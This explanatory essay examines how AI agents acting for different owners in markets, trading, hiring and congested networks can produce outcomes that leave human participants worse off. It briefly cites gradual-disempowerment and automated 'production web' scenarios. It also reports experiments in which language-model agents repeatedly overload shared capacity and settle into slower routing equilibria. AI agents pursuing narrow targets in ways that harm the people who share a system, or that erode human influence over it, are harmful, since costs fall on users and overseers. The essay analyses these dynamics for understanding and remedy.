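# How AI-run markets and infrastructure could produce outcomes that benefit no human participant

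## What it means for an outcome to benefit no human participant

Companies and public bodies increasingly leave bidding, pricing, routing and the balancing of electricity supply to software. Much of that software consists of AI agents, which choose and carry out actions with little human direction. Each agent works towards a target that somebody set for it, on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. When many agents interact in one market or network, their combined actions can produce a result that nobody chose. That result could leave every human participant worse off, or channel resources into machinery from which no person benefits. The human participants are the people who use, own, work in or invest in the market or network.

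### Two firms and a bidding system

Take two firms that compete for the same contracts and earn 50 a year each. A vendor offers an AI bidding system for 10 a year. The system brings in no new business, but it moves 20 of profit from the rival to the firm that runs it.

| | Firm B does not buy | Firm B buys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A does not buy | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 30, B earns 60 |
| Firm A buys | A earns 60, B earns 30 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

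Buying a system raises A's profit from 50 to 60 if B has none, and from 30 to 40 if B already has one. B faces the same figures, so both buy, the two transfers of 20 cancel, and each firm ends up with 40. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A firm that cancelled its subscription alone would drop to 30. The outcome is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that some feasible alternative is better for at least one participant and worse for none. Here, both firms would be better off if neither bought, since each would earn 50 instead of 40.

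The missing 20 has gone to the vendor. Its owners don't take part in the bidding market, so a human being can gain even when no participant does. How much of the 20 is a real loss depends on the vendor's costs. Suppose it spends 6 per system on electricity, chips and engineers' time. It then spends 12 on two systems whose efforts cancel out, and keeps 8 as profit. Each firm could instead pay the vendor 5 not to supply the systems. The firms would keep 45 apiece, the vendor would have 10 instead of 8, and everyone would be better off. If the systems cost nothing to run, no such deal exists, because the whole 20 is a transfer from one set of owners to another.

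Traps of this kind entered the discussion of AI largely through Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In 2014 he collected cases in which competitors give up something they value for an advantage that disappears once everybody has done the same, such as arms races, sweatshops and fish farms that pollute a shared lake. He named the pattern Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice. His *Ascended Economy?* (2016) extended the idea to firms that software owns and runs. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slower route, in which society optimises ever harder for whatever it can easily measure. Such a target is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the principal wants that can diverge from it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) identified competitive pressure as the cause, regardless of which systems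 are involved, and coined "production web" for automated companies that supply one another without human input. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argued that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society step by step, without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine.

An early critique, *slaying alexanders moloch*, replies to Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". It argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and suggests that the outcome would be different if people were only 95% selfish. That much goodwill would not be enough for the two firms. If A's owner counted B's losses at 5% of her own, buying would still be worth 9 to her, because she would gain 10 and subtract 5% of the 20 that B loses. She would decline only if she counted B's losses at more than half of her own. Mild goodwill can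 achieve more where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, though an AI agent has only as much goodwill as its target includes. A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The bidding example does not need that assumption, because the system only has to be good enough to move 20.

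### Three meanings of the claim

"No human participant benefits" can mean at least three things, and they hold in different circumstances.

The mildest case is a shared loss, in which every participant is worse off than in some feasible alternative. The two firms each get 40 when they could have had 50, though they may still be far better off than with no business at all.

A loss from taking part is harsher, because every participant is worse off than if they had stayed out. The firms would meet this test if their owners could have earned 45 by investing the money elsewhere. Such a loss is also harder to sustain, since participants will leave unless they have already sunk money into the system, are bound by a contract, cannot do without the network, or have not noticed their agent's losses. What a firm would earn by staying out also depends on whether its rival does the same. A firm that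 refuses the bidding system on its own earns 30, because its rival's system still draws profit away from it, while two firms that both refuse earn 50.

Another case is no human return, in which resources go to running and enlarging automated systems and no person receives the proceeds. The bidding example doesn't qualify, because the vendor makes a profit. It would qualify if the vendor were itself an automated company that spent the whole 20 on servers and better bidding systems, paid no dividend and sold its improvements only to other automated companies. Its purchases would add to measured output, but nobody would have more to consume. If the servers and electricity had another use, this would also be a shared loss, since the participants could have divided them up and all had more. Living standards could still rise, because people may be receiving more every year from the rest of the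 economy.

To tell whether a given case fits any of these descriptions, one has to ask compared with what, counting whom, and over what period.

Whether an outcome counts as a benefit can depend on the baseline it is compared with. An income of 40 is a loss compared with the 50 that the firms earned before bidding systems existed, but a gain compared with the 30 that a firm would earn if it alone gave up its system. An owner deciding whether to renew a subscription needs to compare 40 with 30, while a regulator deciding whether to restrict the systems needs to compare it with 50.

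The answer depends just as much on who is counted. If the vendor's owners are included, somebody gains. Customers may gain too, depending on how the system moves its 20. If it wins contracts by offering lower prices, customers receive part of what the firms lose, and it is no longer true that nobody benefits. The example assumed that customers don't gain this way, but a real case would have to show it.

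Whether an outcome benefits anyone can also depend on the period measured. Suppose A buys its system a year before B does. A earns 60 in the first year and 40 in the second, the same total of 100 it would have earned if neither firm had ever bought. After three years it has 140 instead of 150, and it falls another 10 behind each year after that. Measured over the first year alone, the investment would look successful. A short period can also hide a benefit, since spending on machines that yields nothing for people this year may be ordinary investment whose returns they consume later.

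### What a competitive market guarantees

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics gives economists a reason to expect better results from markets than the two firms produce. It holds that, under certain conditions, when a market is in competitive equilibrium, no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out those conditions and examines what happens to them in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. Markets must be complete, so that everything people care about has a price or an owner. Buyers and sellers must be price-takers, too small to influence the prices they face. And transactions must have no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no say in the decision and that are not included in the price.

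To prove this, suppose that some other feasible arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle of goods must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, because a cheaper bundle would leave them money to buy something slightly better. (This assumes that some small change in what people buy could always make them slightly better off.) Together, the new bundles are therefore worth more at market prices than the present ones. But profit-seeking producers already make the most valuable output that the available resources allow at those prices, so the new arrangement is not feasible.

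The argument can fail at several points in automated markets and networks. One is unpriced effects, as when a car joins a full road, or a computing job joins an overloaded server, and delays everyone behind it without paying for the delay. Another is contests such as the bidding war. When A buys its system, B loses 20, and the price A pays doesn't cover that loss. Ordinary competition also takes profit from rivals, but customers gain that amount through lower prices. When two bidding systems cancel each other out, no customer gains what the bidders lose.

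The first welfare theorem assumes that agents take prices as given. This assumption fails when an agent is large or fast enough to move the price it reacts to, as when pricing software settles on high prices or trading programs respond to each other's orders. The theorem also covers only markets in equilibrium, so it doesn't apply while such programs are driving a market through a runaway feedback loop.

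Markets are incomplete when people cannot buy something that matters to them. A household pays for its electricity but has no practical way to pay a distant data centre not to disconnect at the wrong moment. People not yet born cannot trade with those who decide today how much to invest. The proof can also fail when growth continues forever, because with no last generation the sum of everyone's bundles can be infinite, and then the contradiction does not arise.

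The theorem also assumes that whoever chooses is the person whose welfare counts, which usually goes unstated because it is obvious when people do their own shopping. Pricing and bargaining agents violate this assumption when they serve their owners badly. Automated firms that trade mainly with one another might violate it more radically, because many layers of software could separate a purchase from anything a person wants.

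### Agents that choose for someone else

Perrier rebuilds the theorem around this last condition. In his scheme, a tool makes no choices and has no welfare. A delegate chooses on behalf of a principal, under an objective that need not match the principal's welfare, and its own satisfaction doesn't count. He also allows for two categories of AI system whose welfare would count, those that function as self-directed economic actors and those that are sentient, but he doesn't claim that any current system belongs to either. The same allocation can be efficient or wasteful depending on whose welfare counts. Asking whether an outcome benefits any human participant means choosing to count only people.

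A delegate's divergence is its objective minus its principal's welfare:

D = U − W

U is the score that a purchase earns under the delegate's objective, and W is the principal's welfare from the same purchase, measured on the same scale. If the divergence between them, D, is zero for every possible purchase, the delegate chooses as the principal would. Otherwise, someone has to build the cost of the divergence into the prices the principal faces, so that the delegate's choice is again one the principal would have made. Perrier suggests doing this through liability, audits and disclosure of the reward model (the learned scoring rule that guides the AI system).

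Delegates can hire other delegates. The first departs from the principal's welfare by some amount, each later one departs from the objective of the delegate before it, and the last delegate's total divergence is the sum of these steps. Suppose a woman can buy a product worth 10 to her or another worth 5. Her shopping agent consults a sourcing agent, which relies on a ranking agent. Each adopts the previous scores but adds 2 to the inferior product, perhaps because its sellers supply more reviews. The shopping agent scores the inferior product at 7, the sourcing agent at 9 and the ranking agent at 11. The ranking agent picks it, and she gets 5 less than she could have, although no single agent's addition would have changed the choice by itself.

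Alexander had raised much the same possibility in *Ascended Economy?*, where he imagined a hundred layers between a raw-materials company and any human customer, each slightly "skew" to the one below. In Perrier's sum, the danger depends on whether the links err in the same direction. If a hundred links each err by 1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically around 10. If they all err in the same direction, the total is 100. Agents that share a model or training data are more likely to err together, so the length of the chain is a poor guide to the risk without knowing how similar its links are.

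Perrier also derives a limit on the principal's loss. In well-behaved cases, the loss is at most the divergence on the purchase the delegate makes minus the divergence on the best purchase, and never more than twice the largest divergence anywhere in the budget. For the woman with the shopping agent, the loss is 5, the difference in divergence is 6, and twice the largest divergence is 12. A delegate whose objective is nearly right can therefore do its principal only limited harm through its purchases for her.

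This is somewhat reassuring about badly specified agents, but not about the two firms. Each firm's bidding system did exactly what a profit-seeking owner would have wanted, given the other firm's choice, and both owners lost 10. The ceiling applies only to what a principal's delegate does with that principal's budget. It does not limit the losses that principals inflict on one another through delegates that work perfectly, and aligning each agent better with its own owner would not reduce those losses.

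If a delegate's divergence goes uncorrected, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market outcome is efficient, but Perrier does not claim that this proves the outcome is inefficient. People who shop for themselves also make mistakes and spend time on it, so a market of slightly wrong agents could still serve them better than shopping for themselves would. Showing that a particular market causes harm requires evidence from that market.

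Two of his other examples concern how to tell who has gained. In one, an AI company sells a useful service cheaply while shaping its customers' attention and preferences. The customers may say they are satisfied, but the company has helped form the standards they judge by, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they are better off. In the other, AI-generated certificates become so convincing that buyers can no longer tell authentic goods from fraudulent ones, and both sell at the same price. An observer then cannot learn from the price which buyers got what they paid for. Perrier grants that economists have long known all these failures under other names. He argues that AI makes them more common and larger, an empirical claim that he does not test with his model.

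Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not address how people share the gains. An economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient, because any change would make that person worse off. In the bidding market, 100 for A and nothing for B would be as efficient as 50 each. Likewise, the claim that no human benefits, taken literally, is false if even one shareholder gains, however many other people lose. An automated market that enriched a few owners and impoverished everyone else would therefore not fit the claim, and it might still be efficient by the theorem's standard.

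## Contests in which each side's gains cancel the other's

The two firms in the earlier example bought bidding systems that moved profit between them without creating any. This is one example of a contest in which each participant's reward depends on how its effort compares with everyone else's. In such contests, better software on one side mostly raises the effort the other side needs to keep its place. Economists can calculate the waste in a simple model, and they have measured the sums at stake in share trading.

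### Spending on a fixed prize

The standard model takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. In a Tullock contest, n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and the others spend Y between them, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending raises the firm's chance of winning by about Y/(x + Y)². The firm therefore keeps spending until V × Y/(x + Y)² has fallen to 1, the cost of that unit. If all the rivals are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

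x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together the n firms spend V(n − 1)/n, where V is the value of the prize. With five firms and a prize of 100, each spends 16 and the total is 80. A one-in-five chance of winning 100 is worth 20, so each firm expects a profit of 4. Drawing lots would have given each firm an expected 20 at no cost, so the contest leaves all of them worse off by an expected 16.

The result is worse if the prize is money the five firms already held, such as business from existing customers. Each firm starts with 20, spends 16 competing, and wins back 20 on average, so its expected loss is 16 compared with all five staying out. A firm cannot avoid this loss by quitting alone, because it would save the 16 but lose its 20.

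Now suppose one firm installs an AI system that makes each unit of its spending count double. Once all five firms have adjusted their budgets, that firm's chance of winning rises from 20% to about 56%, and its expected profit rises from 4 to about 31. The other four firms' expected profits fall to about 1.2 each, which gives them a strong reason to install the same system. When they do, the advantages cancel out, and all five firms return to spending 16 and expecting a profit of 4, minus the cost of the system.

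Automation could also make a small lead more decisive. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* sets out a general form of the contest, in which each rival's spending is raised to a power R before the shares are calculated. The example above used R = 1. With R = 1.25, each of the five firms spends 20 instead of 16, so their total spending equals the value of the prize. As R grows without limit, the contest becomes an auction in which the highest bidder always wins and every bidder pays their own bid, including the losers.

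These figures are benchmarks, and real contestants may spend more or less. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) showed that if the value contestants place on each extra pound of winnings falls fast enough, they can spend more than a small prize is worth in money and much less than a large one is.

### The race to trade first

Share trading offers the best measurements of a contest between automated systems. A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called an order book. Firms called market makers post offers on both sides and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. They supply liquidity, meaning that investors can trade immediately at close to the going price.

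Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the contest to the exchanges' rules. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one at a time, so one message is always first, even when many firms learn the same thing at the same instant.

Suppose a market maker offers a share at £10.00, and a jump in share-index futures in Chicago makes it worth £10.05. Six equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same time. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while the other five try to buy at the old price, a practice called sniping. The market maker's message has a one-in-six chance of arriving first, so five times in six it sells for 5p too little. It has to charge all its customers a wider spread to cover these losses.

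A firm that cuts a microsecond (a millionth of a second) from its reaction time could win nearly every such race until the others catch up, and then its odds return to one in six. Because only the order of arrival matters, firms have a reason to keep getting faster whatever speed they have reached. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) lists what firms have bought in response, including microwave links, transoceanic cables, specialised hardware and rooftop space next to exchanges. In about a decade, the time differences that firms compete over shrank from milliseconds to microseconds and even nanoseconds.

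For years nobody could tell how much money was at stake across the market, because ordinary trading records show only the winners. An order that arrives too late to snipe fails and never changes the order book, and neither does a cancellation that arrives too late. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange, including the failure notices. Aquilina and colleagues analysed about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, covering the 350 largest listed companies. They counted a cluster of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

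- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to trade, and the rest tried either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

For the last condition, they took the time the exchange needed to answer the first message and added 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction they observed. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

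The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, one or two pairs a day would have arrived as close together as those in a race. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares.

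Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, as one would expect in a contest between near equals. Their gains only partly cancelled, however. The same six did about 80% of the successful sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that snipers hit, so much of what they won came from slower firms.

An average race was worth about £2, but together the races were worth 42p for every £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that removing them would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. The estimate ranged from 7% to 42% as they varied how close together messages had to be, and how many firms had to take part, to count as a race. Applied to stock markets worldwide, their main estimate comes to about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015 and leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

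The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, V in Tullock's formula, not what they spend on speed. Six equal rivals in the simple contest would spend five-sixths of it, or about $4 billion. A race in which the first message takes everything rewards a small lead more than the simple contest does, but the study didn't measure spending, so it is unknown how much of the prize is wasted and how much is kept as profit.

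Later researchers have often lacked such data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the public data feed of CME, the Chicago futures exchange, where orders reach the matching computer within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation for this timing, but the feed omits failed attempts, so it does not show the losers.

### Batch auctions as a remedy

Budish and colleagues proposed changing how exchanges match orders rather than restricting traders. Under frequent batch auctions, an exchange would collect sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at the single price where supply meets demand. Arriving earlier within an interval would bring no advantage.

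In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its £10.00 offer before the auction. If it didn't, the five snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.05 and return most of the gain to the market maker. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that would happen about one time in 10,000.

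The main objection to batch auctions is that they delay price discovery. Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that no trades happen between auctions, so nobody can learn from the latest price. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders are forced to wait and don't know whether their orders will go through. In a simulation that Aldridge reports from her own related work, an ordinary public exchange produced 52% more welfare than a batch auction, partly because batching made even the most urgent traders wait. How far that result applies elsewhere depends on the length of the wait, and a tenth of a second would matter very little to a pension fund.

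The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, which provides some real evidence on batching. According to Aldridge, researchers found that liquidity and price accuracy improved for small and medium-sized companies, while accuracy hardly changed for large ones. This counts against batching in thinly traded shares. But Taiwan had held auctions every five seconds, an interval fifty times as long as a tenth of a second. After the switch, faster traders also captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more, as one would expect if continuous trading had brought back a speed race.

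Europe also has batch auctions, but they run alongside continuous markets and mostly use prices set there. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in a 2019 review that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to reference prices set elsewhere. The auctions can protect the people who use them, but they aren't evidence of how well batch auctions would set prices without a continuous market to copy. Their use has grown since 2022, and in April 2026 the authority asked for new evidence on how the mix of venues affects prices.

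Major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions as their main design when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the proposal. One likely reason is that ending the race would threaten their income. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, modern exchanges make their money from data and speed, not trading fees.

The exchanges' owners are therefore among the people who gain, along with the leading trading firms and the sellers of chips and cables. As with the vendor of the bidding systems, their net gain is only what remains after costs. *Liquid Speed* (2019) estimates that up to 90% of exchanges' high-capacity infrastructure sits idle for 90% of a typical trading day. Exchanges build it for brief surges when algorithms trade on the same signal, and they recover part of the cost from the traders' profits.

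Automated trading as a whole has also benefited investors by narrowing spreads and making prices more informative. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The benefits of electronic markets are therefore weak evidence that the latest gains in speed are valuable.

Setting aside the danger of market crashes, the speed race comes closest to a shared loss. In the original model, every firm has to pay for speed, competition erodes the firms' profits, and investors bear the cost through wider spreads. Ending the race could then make investors better off without hurting the traders. In practice, a few firms earn large profits from the race and would lose from reform unless compensated, so it does not meet the strict definition. Investors don't lose by taking part either, since one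 who pays an extra 42p on £10,000 still has good reason to trade. The trading firms' owners and employees also collect the proceeds, so some people do benefit.

### AI-written job applications

Applying for a job is also a contest, but the effort applicants put in can help employers choose between them. Tailoring a letter to a particular post takes time. If able workers find this easier, they will write better letters, and employers can use the letters to identify them even if writing has nothing to do with the job. Economists call this signalling. A language model lets everyone send a tailored letter with almost no effort, which saves applicants time but can make the letters useless as a signal.

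Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short projects, in *Making Talk Cheap*. Galdin said employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). The economists used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job description, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it.

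Before language models spread, an application that was better tailored by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, workers tended to have spent less effort on the better-tailored ones.

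Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by building a model of the market from data that predated language models, then simulating what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to ask for higher pay, and without a way to show their ability they lost jobs to workers who asked for less. Reputation scores and other visible details couldn't replace the lost information, since they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

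In the simulation, average wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even counting the time they saved on writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because the savings from lower wages outweighed the losses from weaker hires. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%. These figures are simulated effects of losing the signal completely. They don't describe observed changes in who got jobs, and they exclude other effects of AI, such as making workers more productive.

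Other studies also point to a loss of information, but they disagree about whether applicants gain from using AI. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that access to an AI letter-writing tool on Freelancer.com helped workers write better-tailored letters and get more replies from employers. The weakest writers improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which AI also improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. The Freelancer.com workers may have benefited from adopting the tool early, since only a minority of applications used it.

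Employers can respond with better screening, but its benefits may be limited. If AI improved every application by the same amount, the ranking of candidates would not change. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) analyses the case where some applicants are much better than others at producing impressive material with little effort. As those differences grow, an employer finds it harder to distinguish ability from easily produced polish under any screening rule, including rules that hire partly at random. At best, it selects essentially the same people as it would by judging only the qualities it can observe directly.

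AI screening could even lead applicants to compete over which model they use. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality. An applicant would then gain an advantage by paying for the favoured model, but would lose it once everyone else did the same.

Some employers are moving away from written material altogether. In the survey behind *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), 75% of hiring professionals said they had difficulty assessing candidates now that AI is available, and only 27% were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill. Many were turning to interviews in which they could watch candidates work. These answers reflect recruiters' opinions of their methods and don't show how often they choose the wrong person, but live interviews take time that a letter used to save both sides.

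Unlike the speed race, the contest for jobs takes less effort with AI. Applicants used to spend hours on applications, but that effort conveyed information, which in the simulation was worth more than the time saved. The 1% loss also leaves out what both sides now spend on AI tools and extra interviews, since the model assumes that writing takes no time or money.

Even so, hiring on Freelancer.com meets none of the three definitions. Less able workers find more work, employers roughly break even, and the companies that sell the AI tools earn revenue. Able workers bear most of the losses because they can no longer stand out as they used to. The outcome would become a shared loss only if the cost of the tools and the extra screening outweighed the gains of both the less able workers and the employers.

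## AI agents sharing roads, power and computing capacity

Drivers, electricity users and people running computing jobs can harm one another simply by using the same capacity at the same time. AI agents can also cause this kind of harm, called an externality, when they choose routes, charge batteries or request processors. Mathematicians have calculated how much self-interested users can waste, and researchers have recently begun to test whether language models waste less.

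### How a new road can slow everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers using it, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts on a wide road and ends on a narrow one. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone arrives after 65 minutes.

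The city then opens a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to do this arrives in 40 minutes instead of 65, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes a wide road takes, so every driver has a reason to switch whatever the others do. Once they have all switched, the trip takes everyone 80 minutes, and it would take 85 for a driver who went back to a wide road.

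This is a shared loss in the strict sense, because closing the link would save each of the 4,000 drivers 15 minutes. It happens even if no one makes a mistake or wishes the others harm.

The price of anarchy measures such losses. For traffic, it is the total travel time when each driver picks their own fastest route, divided by the lowest total that coordination could achieve. A coordinator minimising that total would send 500 drivers across the link, giving them a 45-minute trip, while the other 3,500 would take 67.5 minutes. The average would be 64.7 minutes, compared with 80 without coordination, so the price of anarchy is about 1.24. The 3,500 drivers would still be 2.5 minutes slower than before the link opened, so the lowest total travel time isn't the best result for everyone.

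Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is never above 4/3 if delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the total. The limit holds for a network of any shape, and two roads are enough to reach it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one whose travel time is proportional to its traffic, reaching an hour when all 1,000 use it. Everyone picks the second road because it is never slower, and together they spend 1,000 hours, compared with 750 if they split evenly between the roads.

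The 4/3 limit is less reassuring for systems that become congested suddenly, because the worst case has no fixed limit when delay rises with a high power of traffic. The worst case also rises, to 2.5, when a few agents each control an equal and indivisible share of the traffic, even if delay increases linearly with traffic.

Data networks can suffer from the same problem. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) describes a small network in which six packets do best when they split evenly between two paths, at a routing cost of 83 per packet. A greedy routing program sends each packet wherever the cost looks lowest, and it doesn't keep to the even split after an extra connection opens between the paths.

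However, new capacity usually helps. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) calculates the equilibrium for two networks, with 100 travellers starting from each of two places. In a version of Braess's network, a new link raises the total cost from 300 to 400 and the price of anarchy from 1 to 1.33. In a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, two extensions lower the total cost from 9,700 to 7,349 and then to 6,648. The price of anarchy stays at 1 because the routes travellers prefer for themselves are also the best ones for the group.

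In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 language-model agents repeatedly chose routes on a Braess network. Their behaviour was closest to the equilibrium prediction when their prompts summarised past rounds, showed how much better the best route would have been, and left out most of what the other agents had done. With the link open, this behaviour leads the agents to the slower outcome, even though it would normally count as good play.

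### Navigation apps

A navigation app could cause the same trouble by showing drivers quick routes they would otherwise miss. If nobody knew about the new link, all 4,000 drivers would still arrive in 65 minutes. But an app also steers people around accidents and spreads traffic onto roads with spare room, so theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Simulations suggest that routing apps bring traffic closer to the selfish equilibrium. *Regrets in Routing Networks* (Cabannes et al., 2019) found this in several networks, including a detailed model of Los Angeles. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (Thai et al., 2016) found that wider use of apps moved traffic from motorways onto small local roads. Residents of those roads bear the noise and danger whether or not they drive.

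Drivers lose more time the further the equilibrium is from the best possible traffic pattern. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2008) modelled traffic in Boston, London and New York. At the worst traffic levels, trips in Boston took about 30% longer under selfish routing than under coordinated routing, and closing certain streets would have reduced the total delay. The study shows how large the harm can be, but it did not examine navigation apps.

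There is also evidence that navigation apps help the people who use them. *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (Arora et al., 2021), a Google study that simulated traffic in Salt Lake City, estimated that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. Google has an interest in that result, and the traffic data came from the pandemic, when roads were quieter than usual.

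None of these studies compares a real city with and without navigation apps, so it is still unclear whether the apps have made congestion worse overall. The studies suggest that app users often benefit while some residents of side streets are worse off, which is very different from an outcome that benefits nobody.

### Asking for a share of a fixed supply

Roads slow down gradually, but a charging station or a wireless channel may have a hard limit. In the simplest model, each of N agents decides each round whether to request one unit from a system with capacity C. If no more than C agents request a unit, each gets one. If more do, the system overloads and none of them gets one. The outcome is worse if equipment starts to disconnect itself from the grid. The economist Brian Arthur introduced the problem in 1994 with the example of a bar, El Farol, that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

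Good forecasting doesn't prevent overload. If all the agents expect low demand, they all request capacity and the forecast is wrong. Agents that reason alike are especially likely to make the same choice at once. Each agent could instead make requests at random with probability C/N, where C is the number of units available and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two units, each agent makes a request half the time, and demand still exceeds capacity in 5 rounds out of 16 on average.

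Requesting at random is still a low standard. Four agents that decide by coin flip whether to request a unit obtain, on average, only one of the two available units per round, because some rounds are overloaded and others have too few requests. If the agents took turns in pairs, they would use both units every round and never overload the system.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial language models in groups of three or four, with one or two units of capacity available to each group. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in total. The prompts stated the group size and the number of units, reported recent demand, and often gave the agent a personality. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was room or stayed out when there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

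With four agents and two units of capacity, smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5%. Both groups did worse than agents that decided by coin flip, which overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

In groups of three with one unit, the results depended heavily on personality:

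| How the three agents decided | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious language models | 25% |
| At random, with probability 1/3 | 25.9% (calculated) |
| At random, with probability 1/2 | 50% (calculated) |
| Contrarian language models | 70% |
| Language models that followed trends | 81% |
| Optimistic language models | 89% |

Similar reasoning, which Mori and Johnson suggest made the agents act together, can't fully explain the overloads. Overloading a two-unit system takes at least three requests, so if average demand had been two, overloads could have occurred in at most 67% of rounds, however closely the agents' choices matched. The larger models must therefore also have asked too often. The optimists' choices were nearly uncorrelated, and three agents that each independently asked 80% of the time would overload a one-unit system in about 90% of rounds.

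The scoring also gave agents little reason to back down. When three agents ask for two units, all three lose a point. If one of them stays out next time, there is no overload and its two rivals benefit, but it still loses a point for having stayed out. Exceeding capacity by one agent is therefore an equilibrium.

The comparison of large and small models is weak evidence that more capable models do worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in the amount of randomness added to their choices. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. If four agents overload the system in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from groups of four in a category whose members took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average.

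That category is one of three "tribes" in the paper, which compares the agents to the stranded schoolboys in *Lord of the Flies*. Nearly half the agents were "opportunistic". They asked for a unit in 85% of rounds and rarely got one, and three of them asked in every round without ever succeeding. About a quarter were "conservative". They asked in 20% of rounds and went without a unit for an average of 74 rounds at a stretch. The remaining "aggressive" agents asked in 59% of rounds and had the most success. The tribes are statistical clusters of agents from different experiments, and most members of a tribe never interacted.

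### When diverse models help

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used seven versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are much smaller models of a kind that could run inside a car or a medical device. The capacity ranged from one unit to six. Unlike the commercial models, these agents had no information about N or C.

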